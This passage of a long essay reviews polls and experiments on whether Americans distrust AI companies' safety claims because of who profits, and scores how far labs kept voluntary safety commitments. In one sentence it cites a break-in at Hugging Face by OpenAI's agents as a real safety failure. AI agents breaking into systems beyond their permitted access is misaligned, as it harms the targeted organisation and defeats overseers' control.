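Most people also don't bring up profit unprompted. YouGov used an AI interviewer to let Americans talk about AI in their own words, and found that 32 percent raised corporate responsibility. That topic included profit motives, transparency and how clearly companies explain their products, so fewer than a third can have mentioned profit under that heading.

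### Trust in the companies

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on September 30, found that 45 percent had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29 percent answered "not so much". 21 percent had some trust, and 3 percent had a lot.

Other pollsters have asked about companies rather than their leaders. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27 percent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. These questions cover hospitals, banks and shops that use AI as well as the labs that build it, so they are only a rough guide to what people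 think of OpenAI or Anthropic.

Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over through YouGov's panel in November and December 2025. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Anthropic had little to gain from publishing that number, although it presented the results alongside its own proposal for mandatory independent testing.

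AI companies are not among the most disliked businesses in America. In the Verasight survey, 37 percent of respondents thought they did more harm than good and 27 percent thought the reverse. Opinions of oil and gas companies were similar (40 percent and 25 percent), but many more respondents thought social media companies (51 percent) and tobacco companies (75 percent) did more harm than good.

The trend only weakly supports the idea that the owners' growing fortunes cause the distrust. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59 percent of respondents had little or no confidence in companies in February 2026, the same share as in August 2024, although the labs' valuations had soared in between. Democrats and Republicans had given similar answers in 2024, but by 2026, 65 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans lacked confidence. People in both parties could read the same news about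 AI fortunes, so politics probably explains more of this split than the fortunes do. However, SpaceX and Anthropic went public after the survey, so it doesn't measure how people reacted to those listings.

### Safety claims and independent testing

None of these figures measures belief in a safety claim. Verasight came closer when it asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Forty-three percent of respondents thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies by favoring established firms and blocking competition. Another 9 percent thought the companies mainly wanted to protect the public, 15 percent thought the two motives were equal, and 33 percent weren't sure.

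This is good evidence that people suspect the labs' motives when the labs talk about safety. But it is easier to be cynical about a lab's request for a law than about a measurement it reports. Someone can think Anthropic wants rules that would hurt its rivals and still believe its report that a model failed a test.

While Anthropic and the federal government were fighting over the safety of a new model, Verasight asked people which of the two they trusted more to determine whether it was safe. Thirty percent chose the government and 14 percent chose Anthropic, a ratio of about two to one. The remaining 56 percent weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, so most of the public had not yet decided whether to believe the lab.

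People are far more certain that they want outsiders involved. The same survey found that 89 percent support independent review of the most powerful models before release, and the same share support making companies publish their safety test results, so at least 78 percent must support both. These people would have little reason to demand the companies' own results if they thought them worthless, although some may want them published so that others can look for flaws.

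The questions mentioned no drawbacks to either idea, so respondents could agree without accepting any. Quinnipiac University included a drawback in its September poll, and 86 percent still supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 percent opposed it.

Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup survey that let people choose more than one kind of tester for AI products. Seventy-two percent chose independent experts, 48 percent chose the government, and 37 percent chose each company to test its own. Only 16 percent thought each company should be allowed to write its own rules. More than twice as many people would let a company test its own product as would let it write the rules, which fits the earlier distinction between ability and integrity.

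### Fear of AI alongside distrust of its makers

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in AI company leaders, and 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. At least 47 percent must have given both answers, so they distrust the labs' leaders but share a fear those leaders have expressed many times.

One would expect this pattern if listeners give more weight to admissions that hurt the speaker's interests than to reassurances, but it doesn't prove that they do. People may have got the fear from films, news reports or independent scientists instead. The distrust could also produce some of the fear, since a dangerous technology is more frightening in the hands of people you think are reckless. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent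 were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

There is some evidence that AI leaders' own warnings have changed few minds. In February, the Pew survey found that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October, leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown themselves, but an AP-NORC poll that month found a similar share, 64 percent, who thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The two polls gave respondents slightly different answer choices, which could hide a small change in opinion but probably not a large one.

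Most of the public therefore distrusted the leaders but agreed with them about the pace of AI. People also seem to judge the dangers of AI separately from the remedies companies propose. In Verasight's survey, 85 percent were at least somewhat concerned about AI systems that humans could no longer control or shut down, yet only 9 percent thought the companies' proposed rules were mainly meant to protect the public. Branch took a similar position on the labs' letter about cyberattacks.

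### Popular owners and unfamiliar labs

If the owners' wealth were enough to discredit a company, people would probably dislike Google and Amazon. *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (Blue Rose Research, 2026) reports the results of a December 2025 survey that asked 4,655 people for their opinions of several companies.

| Company | Favorable | Unfavorable | Haven't heard enough |
|---|---|---|---|
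| Google | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| Amazon | 76% | 21% | 3% |
| Facebook | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 29% | 36% | 35% |
| xAI | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| Anthropic | 8% | 13% | 79% |

Three quarters of Americans like Google and Amazon, even though Google's founders are among the richest people in the world and Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Elon Musk did worst among the owners, and his company xAI had three times as many critics as admirers. But Musk is also a divisive political figure, so his wealth may have had little to do with that result.

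The popularity of Google and Amazon doesn't carry over to AI. In the same set of slides, only 27 percent trusted technology companies a lot or some to do the right thing in developing AI. When the firm asked whom people trusted to protect communities from the effects of data centers, large technology companies came last, at 26 percent, behind oil and gas companies at 49 percent. People apparently like Google for its search engine or maps but doubt what it would do with a powerful new technology. A general dislike of rich owners would not explain why people like the company but distrust it on AI.

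The figures for Anthropic weaken any strong claim about public opinion. If 79 percent of people don't know the company well enough to have an opinion of it, they can hardly be rejecting its system cards because of who owns it. Anthropic has since become better known. In June 2026, 51 percent of Verasight's respondents had heard of Claude, and the public offering later brought the company more attention. But people who have heard of Claude don't necessarily know who owns Anthropic.

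### Distrust of government

Americans doubt the government at least as much as they doubt the companies. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, eight points more than had little or no confidence in companies. That share was up from 62 percent in 2024, and among Democrats it rose 20 points to 74 percent. In a CBS News poll, 67 percent also doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately.

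Government agencies have no shareholders, so something besides ownership must be causing much of this doubt. Some people may think the owners have bought the government. Others may think officials are incompetent, dislike the party in power, or distrust every large institution. People in the last group would distrust the labs whoever owned them.

Whether the government or companies rank higher also depends on the question. The government did slightly worse than companies in the Pew survey, slightly better in Anthropic's (20 percent trusted the federal government and 15 percent trusted AI companies), and twice as well in Verasight's question about a single model. The questions cover different things, and a person may expect the government to regulate badly but still prefer its judgment to that of a company selling the product.

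Independent experts did much better in Anthropic's survey, but still reached only 43 percent. Nobody asked respondents whether an expert paid by a lab counts as independent, which leaves that question open for the audit plan of Brundage and his co-authors.

### ITIF's criticism of Blue Rose

Some of the most quoted findings about AI and inequality come from Blue Rose Research's slides on AI and the cost of living. ITIF, a think tank, argued in *Polling as Propaganda* that the slides were a Democratic messaging document presented as a survey.

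ITIF's best example is a question about the government's priorities. One option was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit". The other was to encourage innovation, even if it allowed companies to profit while eliminating American jobs. Respondents preferred helping workers by 58 percent to 20. ITIF objected that the question assumed a conflict between workers and companies, whereas new technology has often raised living standards for both. The objection is fair because someone who rejected that assumption could only answer "not sure".

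ITIF was less persuasive about another finding, that 64 percent of Americans think the country is "rigged for the elite". It accused Blue Rose Research of priming people with this idea and then treating their agreement as confirmation. But the language about a rigged system using AI against ordinary people comes from the firm's summary for readers, and nothing in the slides suggests that respondents saw it. They chose between a statement that the country is rigged for the elite and one that things are mostly fair for people who work hard. A stronger objection is that the question was about America in general, and Blue Rose inferred the connection to AI by placing this result beside others.

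The firm's most relevant question, put to 2,716 people in March 2026, was how much they trusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI will create economic productivity that benefits everyone. Fifty-six percent distrusted these leaders and 36 percent trusted them. Distrust was higher, at 67 percent against 26 percent trust, on a similar question about the more specific claim that AI will not cause widespread job losses.

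Other polls reach similar results without the loaded language. The Economist/YouGov question didn't mention corporations, profits or elites, and 64 percent still thought gains for everyone were unlikely. Pew asked people how much confidence they had in companies, and reversed the order of the answers for some respondents so that the first option would have no advantage. Even ITIF accepted that the anxieties behind Blue Rose's results are real. Its criticism is a good reason to ignore the size of some majorities in the slides, but it doesn't undermine the broader finding that most Americans expect AI's benefits to be shared unequally.

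### Britain, the EU and Asia

Edelman also asked whether people trusted various groups to tell the truth about generative AI, which comes closer than most poll questions to measuring whether people believe a company's claims. The table shows those answers alongside the share of each income group that expected people like them to be left behind.

| Country | Left behind: poorest quarter | Middle half | Richest quarter | Trust CEOs on AI | Trust scientists or AI researchers |
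|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 71% | 60% | 38% | 32% | 60% |
| United States | 65% | 50% | 47% | 27% | 53% |
| Germany | 59% | 50% | 40% | 33% | 55% |
| China | 36% | 25% | 21% | 83% | 87% |
| Brazil | 33% | 35% | 22% | 54% | 72% |

People in China and Brazil were less afraid of being left behind and more willing to believe chief executives. That fits the idea that people find companies more credible when they expect a share of the gains. But this is a comparison of only five countries that differ in many other ways, and people in China may be reluctant to criticize institutions in a survey. The pattern also does not hold among the three richer Western countries. When the income groups are weighted by size, about 57 percent of British respondents expected to be left behind, compared with 53 percent of Americans, yet the British trusted chief executives slightly more.

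Employees also trusted their own chief executive much more than chief executives in general, by 50 percent to 27 percent in the United States and 52 percent to 32 percent in Britain. Their own chief executive usually earns more than they do too, so familiarity seems to matter here, as Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's account of trust would suggest.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. In it, 48 percent agreed that they trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data, and 54 percent trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Trust in government regulation varied widely within Asia, with 81 percent in Singapore, 76 percent in Indonesia and 32 percent in Japan. It was 49 percent in Germany, 42 percent in France and 39 percent in Great Britain. The United States had the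 lowest figure, at 31 percent.

Across 25 countries Pew surveyed in spring 2025, a median of 53 percent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Within the EU, Germans and the Dutch were among the most trusting and Greeks and Italians among the least. People who trust a regulator may worry less about whether a lab is honest, because they expect the regulator to catch false claims. Americans mostly lack that reassurance, so results from the United States may overstate how much the labs' credibility matters elsewhere. None of these international surveys included a question about labs' safety claims.

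### The comparison no pollster has published

No pollster appears to have asked the same people who gains from AI and whether they believe safety claims, then published the answers to one question broken down by the answers to the other. Without that breakdown, polls can't show whether people who think the owners take the gains are also the ones who disbelieve the claims.

YouGov came closest to testing whether views on who benefits from AI are linked to belief in labs' safety claims, but it compared those views with general optimism about AI. Among people who thought AI was likely to create gains for everyone, 55 percent were optimistic about its long-term effects. Among those who thought it unlikely, 69 percent were pessimistic. Optimism covers jobs, schools and many other things besides safety, though, and expecting broad economic gains is almost a form of optimism itself, so the two answers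 were bound to correlate.

Verasight could make a better comparison, because it asked the same 1,690 people whether AI companies had hurt their finances, why the companies propose regulations, and whether they trusted Anthropic or the government to judge a model. However, its published tables for these questions divide the answers only by age. Adults under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to think AI companies had made them worse off (30 percent against 20) and to think the companies' proposals were self-serving (53 percent against 39). This suggests a link between the two beliefs, but the younger group was also slightly more willing to trust Anthropic's judgment of the model (13 percent against 11) and more willing to give AI companies the final say in safety disputes (19 percent against 12). Younger people were also less likely to answer "not sure", which inflates all their other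 figures.

Differences between age groups in other polls suggest the opposite. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 45 percent of adults under 30 thought AI was likely to create gains for everyone, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over. If that belief made companies more credible, young adults should trust them most, but Gallup found that only 20 percent of young adults trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 30 percent a year earlier and below the national figure of 27 percent. Comparing groups across polls can mislead, because the young people who expect shared gains may not be the ones who distrust businesses.

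Party differences fit the suspected link better. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think it very unlikely that everyone would gain (48 percent to 31 percent) and to lack confidence in companies. But opposition to an administration friendly to the industry could easily cause both attitudes among Democrats in 2026. A pollster could partly correct for this by comparing people within the same party who disagree about who benefits. Even then, distrust of the labs might have led people to conclude that the owners would keep the money. Only an experiment that changes one belief and measures the other could rule that out.

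## Whether beliefs about who profits cause disbelief in safety claims

Even if people who think AI enriches its owners are more likely to disbelieve the labs' safety claims, the first belief might not cause the second. People may disbelieve the claims first, perhaps after news of an accident, or a general dislike of AI may cause both.

Dislike of AI could by itself produce a sizable correlation between believing that the owners take the gains and disbelieving safety claims. In a hypothetical public, half the people dislike AI, and of these, 80 percent think the owners take the gains and 80 percent disbelieve safety claims. In the other half, both figures are 40 percent. Within each half, the two beliefs are unrelated. A pollster who didn't ask about dislike of AI would find that 67 percent of those who think the owners take the gains disbelieve the claims, compared with 50 percent of everyone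 else. Yet changing people's minds about who profits would not make anyone believe a safety claim.

Experimenters can get around these problems by showing people the same claim and randomly varying its stated source. Researchers have done this with claims about drug trials and carbon storage.

### Doctors reading industry-funded trials

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues had 269 American internists read summaries of three invented trials of invented drugs. One summary named no funder, one named a large drug company, and one named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The trials had high, medium or low rigor, and the researchers randomly combined funding and rigor. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes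 this design.

Naming a drug company as a trial's funder, rather than naming no funder, cut the odds that a doctor would express more confidence in the results by 29 percent. That would lower an even chance of being confident to about 42 percent. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company funded the trial as when the NIH funded the same trial. Rigor mattered more, since a high-rigor trial roughly tripled those odds compared with a medium-rigor one. The doctors were therefore judging the methods, but they also marked trials down for company funding.

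Kesselheim explained in Medical Xpress' *Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?* (2012) that the doctors marked down good trials about as much as bad ones, and he worried that this would keep sound research from reaching patients. But the doctors' caution may have been reasonable. The Incidental Economist pointed out that a reader can't see whether a company withheld data, left failed trials unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. A rigorous design prevents none of these, so even a well-run trial may deserve less trust, though nobody knows how much less. The same applies to a system card, which could describe one excellent test and omit another that went badly.

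The experiment has a weakness, which NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) mentions in passing. The doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying how funding disclosures affect interpretation, so some may have shown the skepticism they thought a careful doctor should have.

Two European research teams hid the purpose of their experiments from participants, and neither found a clear effect of disclosing industry funding or financial ties. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to rate a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. Those who read that a drug company had paid for it rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10, compared with 4.76 for those who read nothing about funding. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting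 funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French general practitioners summaries of real industry-funded trials. Confidence in the conclusions was 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale when the summary named the funder, and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the authors' financial ties. Chance could easily explain both differences.

All three results are compatible with a small effect of naming the funder, though they seem to conflict. By a standard conversion, the effect on confidence that Kesselheim found is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The French researchers planned their study to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, and the Dutch study's margin of error includes an effect of about a quarter.

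The European studies also compared naming a company as the funder with naming no funder, and a doctor who sees no funder may assume that a company paid. Kesselheim's largest gap was between funding from a company and funding from a public agency. People who read a lab's safety claim already know that a company made it, so reminding them who owns the company may have little effect. Learning that a government institute had reached the same conclusion might have more.

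The Dutch psychiatrists gave an average of 8 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence study results. But those most suspicious of industry funding judged the company-funded summary they read no more harshly than the others did. People can hold a general suspicion without applying it to a particular claim, so polls about AI companies may not show whether people doubt a given safety claim. Whoever had paid for the study, the psychiatrists rated its summary less credible when the new drug beat the existing one (4.29) than when it didn't (5.10).

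### Inferred motives and carbon storage

None of these experiments measured what the doctors thought the funder wanted. Terwel (2009), in *Origins and consequences of public trust*, directly studied the motives people inferred, using the case of carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power plants and buries it underground. Both energy companies and environmental groups were promoting it in the Netherlands at the time. Oil and gas companies were partners in the research program that funded the work, so they had a stake in the findings.

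In the first study, 264 Dutch volunteers each rated either an environmental group or a company. They trusted the environmental groups more, by 5.02 to 4.27 on a seven-point scale, although they thought the two equally competent. They also believed the environmental groups were acting for the public and the companies for themselves. When Terwel controlled for that belief, the gap in trust disappeared.

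Trust was more strongly correlated with the belief that an organization cared about the public (0.46) than with the belief that it was serving itself (−0.23). If the same is true of AI, a lab loses less trust by seeking profit than by appearing to care about nothing else. Many Americans believe the labs have both kinds of motive, according to the CBS News poll. However, this first study measured opinions people already held, so it is open to the same objections as a poll.

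The next two studies were experiments on students at Leiden University. In one, 78 students read an argument for carbon storage from a report supposedly written by either companies or environmental groups. Some read that storage would help the environment and others that it would help the economy. Trust averaged 4.12 when the argument matched the motive students expected from the source and 3.55 when it didn't, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

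The other experiment used only companies and had 51 participants. Trust averaged 2.84 when the companies gave two environmental reasons, 3.84 when they gave two economic ones, and 4.10 when they gave one of each. Students trusted the companies much more when they admitted an economic reason, largely because the companies then seemed more honest. A lab that presents its safety work purely as a public service may therefore arouse more suspicion than one that also says unsafe products are bad for business.

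These students were judging the companies, though, and a safety claim is about the technology. In two further experiments on the technology itself, about 150 students read about an unnamed "Organization A" that either supported or opposed carbon storage. One experiment described the organization as expert or inexpert, and the other as honest or dishonest. The table shows how far students then accepted carbon storage, on a scale from 1 to 7.

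| Description of the organization | Acceptance when it supported storage | Acceptance when it opposed storage |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4.71 | 3.28 |
| Inexpert | 4.25 | 4.60 |
| Honest | 4.78 | 4.11 |
| Dishonest | 3.59 | 4.72 |

Students followed an expert organization's position and more or less ignored an inexpert one's. When they thought the organization was dishonest, they moved away from its position, so they accepted storage less if the organization favored it. Distrust alone doesn't justify that, as the Bayesian example showed, but the students may have assumed that whatever helps a dishonest organization probably hurts everyone else.

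Students rated storage as less risky when an expert organization supported it than when one opposed it (4.22 against 5.12). Whether the organization was honest made no detectable difference to how its position affected these ratings, although doubts about its honesty did change what students were willing to accept. If people react to AI labs in the same way, distrust of the owners would lead them to oppose a model's release without much changing their beliefs about its dangers.

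That conclusion needs caution, because each version of the honesty experiment had only about 19 readers, too few to reveal a small effect on perceived risk. Students also read that the dishonest organization slanted its information to suit its interests, avoided critical questions, and had often misled people. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a bad record at least as much as that of a financial interest.

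### Genetically modified food

Terwel suggested that students who distrusted the organization's honesty rejected its position first and looked for reasons afterward. In the data, their acceptance of storage explained their estimates of its benefits better than those estimates explained their acceptance. This is weak evidence for the order, because the study randomly assigned the descriptions students read but not their acceptance of storage or their judgments of its benefits.

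Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon had made a similar argument about genetically modified food in *Trust in Risk Regulation* (2005), using surveys of the British public. The usual theory, which the psychologist Michael Siegrist had tested on gene technology, was that people who trust the organizations in charge see smaller risks and larger benefits, and so accept the technology. Poortinga and Pidgeon thought the evidence better fitted the opposite order, in which people's overall feeling about modified food shapes what they report about its risks, its benefits and the trustworthiness of its regulators.

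For AI, this means that someone who dislikes chatbots might tell a pollster that the owners are greedy and that the safety tests are worthless, without either opinion causing the other. Fairer ownership would then do little to make the tests more credible. Terwel proposed that both theories may be right: trust in an organization's ability shapes beliefs about a technology, while doubts about its integrity act through people's overall feelings. That would count against the view that the owners' wealth discredits safety claims, because wealth mainly affects how people judge integrity.

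Europeans cared who profited from modified food. Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues ran discussion groups in five countries for *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001), and participants repeatedly asked why the foods were needed and who would benefit. Most of the early crops resisted insects or tolerated weedkiller, which helped farmers and seed companies but gave shoppers little noticeable benefit. In *GM Foods and the Misperception of Risk Perception* (2004), George Gaskell and colleagues used a European survey to argue that many people rejected the foods mainly because they saw no benefit, and less because of perceived risk.

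This is good evidence that beliefs about who gains affect whether people accept a technology, but much weaker evidence that those beliefs make people think a safety assessment is false. A shopper could accept that modified soy was almost certainly safe and still see no reason to take even a tiny risk so that a seed company could earn more.

In a 1996 study that Terwel quotes, Lynn Frewer and colleagues suggested that people have little trust in industry as a source of information about food because they think it is "protecting its own interests". Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed later studies and found that distrust of the food industry predicted opposition to modified food, while trust in scientists and regulators predicted acceptance. These later findings are also correlations, so Poortinga and Pidgeon's objection applies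 to them.

### Surveys about AI

The link between trusting the companies and accepting the technology is less consistent for AI. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, and found that trust in corporate developers did not predict support for developing AI. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and few respondents could have known much about the developers. A person can also support developing AI while doubting its developers' safety claims.

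The same survey included a rough comparison of types of ownership. Respondents rated their confidence in a random selection of organizations, among them technology companies and "a non-profit AI research organization", with OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, as the example. They had about as much confidence in the nonprofit as in technology companies in general, and more in university researchers than in either. Having no shareholders evidently didn't earn an organization much extra trust by itself. But many respondents probably hadn't heard of OpenAI, and they could read in an optional note that technology investors backed it.

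By 2023, trust in the companies predicted some opinions. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed a survey of 1,099 American adults that asked whether the creators of large language models "put safety over profits". They averaged the answers with those to two other questions, about trust in AI companies and about whether AI's creators could control it. Support for slowing AI down was 0.27 standard deviations lower among people who scored one standard deviation higher on this combined measure.

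That figure fell to 0.14 after adjustment for how dangerous people thought AI was. Perhaps distrust of the companies makes AI seem more dangerous, and so makes people want to slow it down. Or perhaps people who fear AI come to distrust whoever builds it. The survey was done at a single time, and its results fit both explanations equally well.

It also contains weak evidence that something more general than profit is involved. Trust in AI companies was strongly correlated (0.68) with trust in governments on AI. Suspicion of rich owners wouldn't explain that, just as it wouldn't explain the polls on distrust of government. Some of the correlation probably arises because the survey asked about both in nearly the same words.

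Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran the largest experiment of this group, with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In this conjoint experiment, each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI and chose between them. The proposals' features varied at random so that the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered. A proposal could aim at safety or innovation, come from governments or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally.

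People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, but only about 3 points more likely if governments wrote the rules instead of technology firms. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments, while Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference overall.

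Governments and firms differ in expertise, legal power and democratic mandate as well as in profit, so the 3 points can't be attributed to profit alone. But the experiment allows an indirect test, because safety rules can cost firms money, while rules that promote innovation usually help them. If people distrusted the firms mainly because of their financial interests, they should have preferred governments by a wider margin for safety rules than for innovation rules. The margin was only 1.3 points wider, which could be due to chance, although a more detailed version of the analysis found a slightly larger and statistically significant difference.

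Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger among people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. This is the opposite of what one would expect if envy of rich owners drove the demand for public control. The better-off may know more about the firms, since people who answered three factual questions about AI correctly also preferred governments more strongly. They also cared less about putting safety before innovation, so greater fear alone does not explain their support for government control.

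People who trusted technology firms more were not significantly more or less likely to think AI needed regulating, but they had a weaker preference for the government writing the rules. People may want a dangerous technology regulated whatever they think of its makers, while their opinion of the makers may affect who they want to write the rules. Both findings came from exploratory analyses, but they give some support for separating whether people believe AI is dangerous from whether they accept a company's authority. Khlaaf also separates these questions when complaining that labs are taking over democratic decisions.

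### How an experiment could test AI safety claims

A direct test would show all participants the same safety claim but vary what they learned about the company's owners. The claim could be Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research. One group would read that founders and investors take most of the profits, another would read that half the profits go to a public fund, and a third would read nothing about ownership. The researchers could assign any ownership to an invented lab, but for a real one they would have to use true facts, such as the size of the Anthropic founders' fortunes or their pledge to give most of the money away.

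Participants would then estimate the probability that the claim was true. They would answer separate questions about whether the lab was skilled, whether it was honest, whether it had the right to decide, and whether it should release the model. Otherwise, the researchers could mistake opposition to the company for disbelief in the claim. The carbon storage experiments clearly show this risk.

If learning about the owners had as large an effect as naming a drug company had on Kesselheim's doctors, the study would need two groups of about 440 people each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Testing whether an outside audit halves the effect would take about 14,000 people, roughly as many as Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, because the study would have to detect a difference between two small effects.

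Some participants should read a warning instead of a reassurance. If people discount statements that serve the speaker, news of the owners' profits should lower belief in the reassurance more than in the warning. If belief in both fell equally, participants might dislike rich companies, or they might regard the warning as advertising. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking participants why they thought the lab made the statement.

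The experiment should also test the reverse, whether doubts about safety affect beliefs about who profits. Randomly chosen participants could read about a real safety failure, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, before saying who they think gains from AI. If reading the story made them more likely to name the owners, then doubts about safety cause at least part of the belief about profit. Both effects could exist and strengthen each other.

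Most Americans already expect AI's gains to be shared unequally, so they might learn nothing new from a paragraph about rich founders. A weak result would then mean little unless the researchers also measured how many participants changed their beliefs about who profits. Suppose the paragraph raised the share who think the owners take the gains from 60 to 75 percent, and lowered the average estimated probability that the safety claim was true by 3 percentage points. If the whole effect came from the 15 percent who changed their minds, their estimates fell by an average of 20 points. That calculation would be wrong if the paragraph also changed participants' view of the lab in other ways, such as by making it seem unusually competent because its founders are so rich.

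## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

People who distrust the labs may be reacting to how the companies behave rather than to who owns them. Sarah Myers West defended public distrust by pointing to the industry's record. Part of that record can be checked, because AI companies have made specific public promises about safety since 2023. If they had kept nearly all of those promises, distrust would look more like a reaction to wealth.

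### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments were meant to last until laws covered the same issues. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using wording from the White House text. Under "research on societal risks", for example, they asked whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. A company got a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. The researchers ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis.

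The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple came last with 13 percent. Average scores varied even more across the eight commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models, so they passed automatically |
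| Public reporting | 64% | All sixteen reported what their models could do; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Working on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
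| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the White House list |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. The paper reports two averages for the commitment to protect them because it scores the data company Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. This is the weakest area by either average.

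### What public documents can miss

A company that received a zero in this study may still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its model weights. A company that kept 90 percent of its promises but published proof of only 60 percent of what it did would score 54 percent, almost exactly the average.

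The scores can also make a company look better than it should. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the same company did something that counteracted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is hard to distinguish from advertising them. The study can't show which of these things the companies would have done without promising anything.

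The promises were vague too. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, or about seven per company. OpenAI finished only three questions ahead of Microsoft, so the order of the top four is fairly uncertain. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never built one could argue that it had promised very little.

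The companies' own accounts don't settle whether they kept their commitments. Meta wrote that it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, which anyone could already read. Salesforce cited its program that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but didn't say that the program covered its AI systems. The researchers rejected both claims. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each commitment next to what the company did about it, though that page is still the company's own account.

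So the study is weak evidence that companies broke their word and much better evidence that outsiders couldn't confirm they had kept it.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because the sixteen signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs around the time of the Paris summit.

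Other companies were late. xAI published a draft in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months and took about six. By May 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to Homewood and colleagues, who relied on a list kept by METR. Two of the twelve, Nvidia and the coding startup Magic, were not among the original sixteen signatories, so at least six of the sixteen had not published one. Two years after Seoul, one signatory, the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute also advised the French company Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework.

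Publishing a framework was easier than keeping the rest of the promise, which was to hold back any model whose risks exceeded the framework's limits. Each company chose its own limits. Homewood and colleagues noted that Meta and OpenAI defined acceptable risk partly by what competitors had already released. A company with such a definition may be able to release a model it considers dangerous without breaking its Seoul promise, provided that a competitor has already released a comparable one.

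### Anthropic's promise to pause

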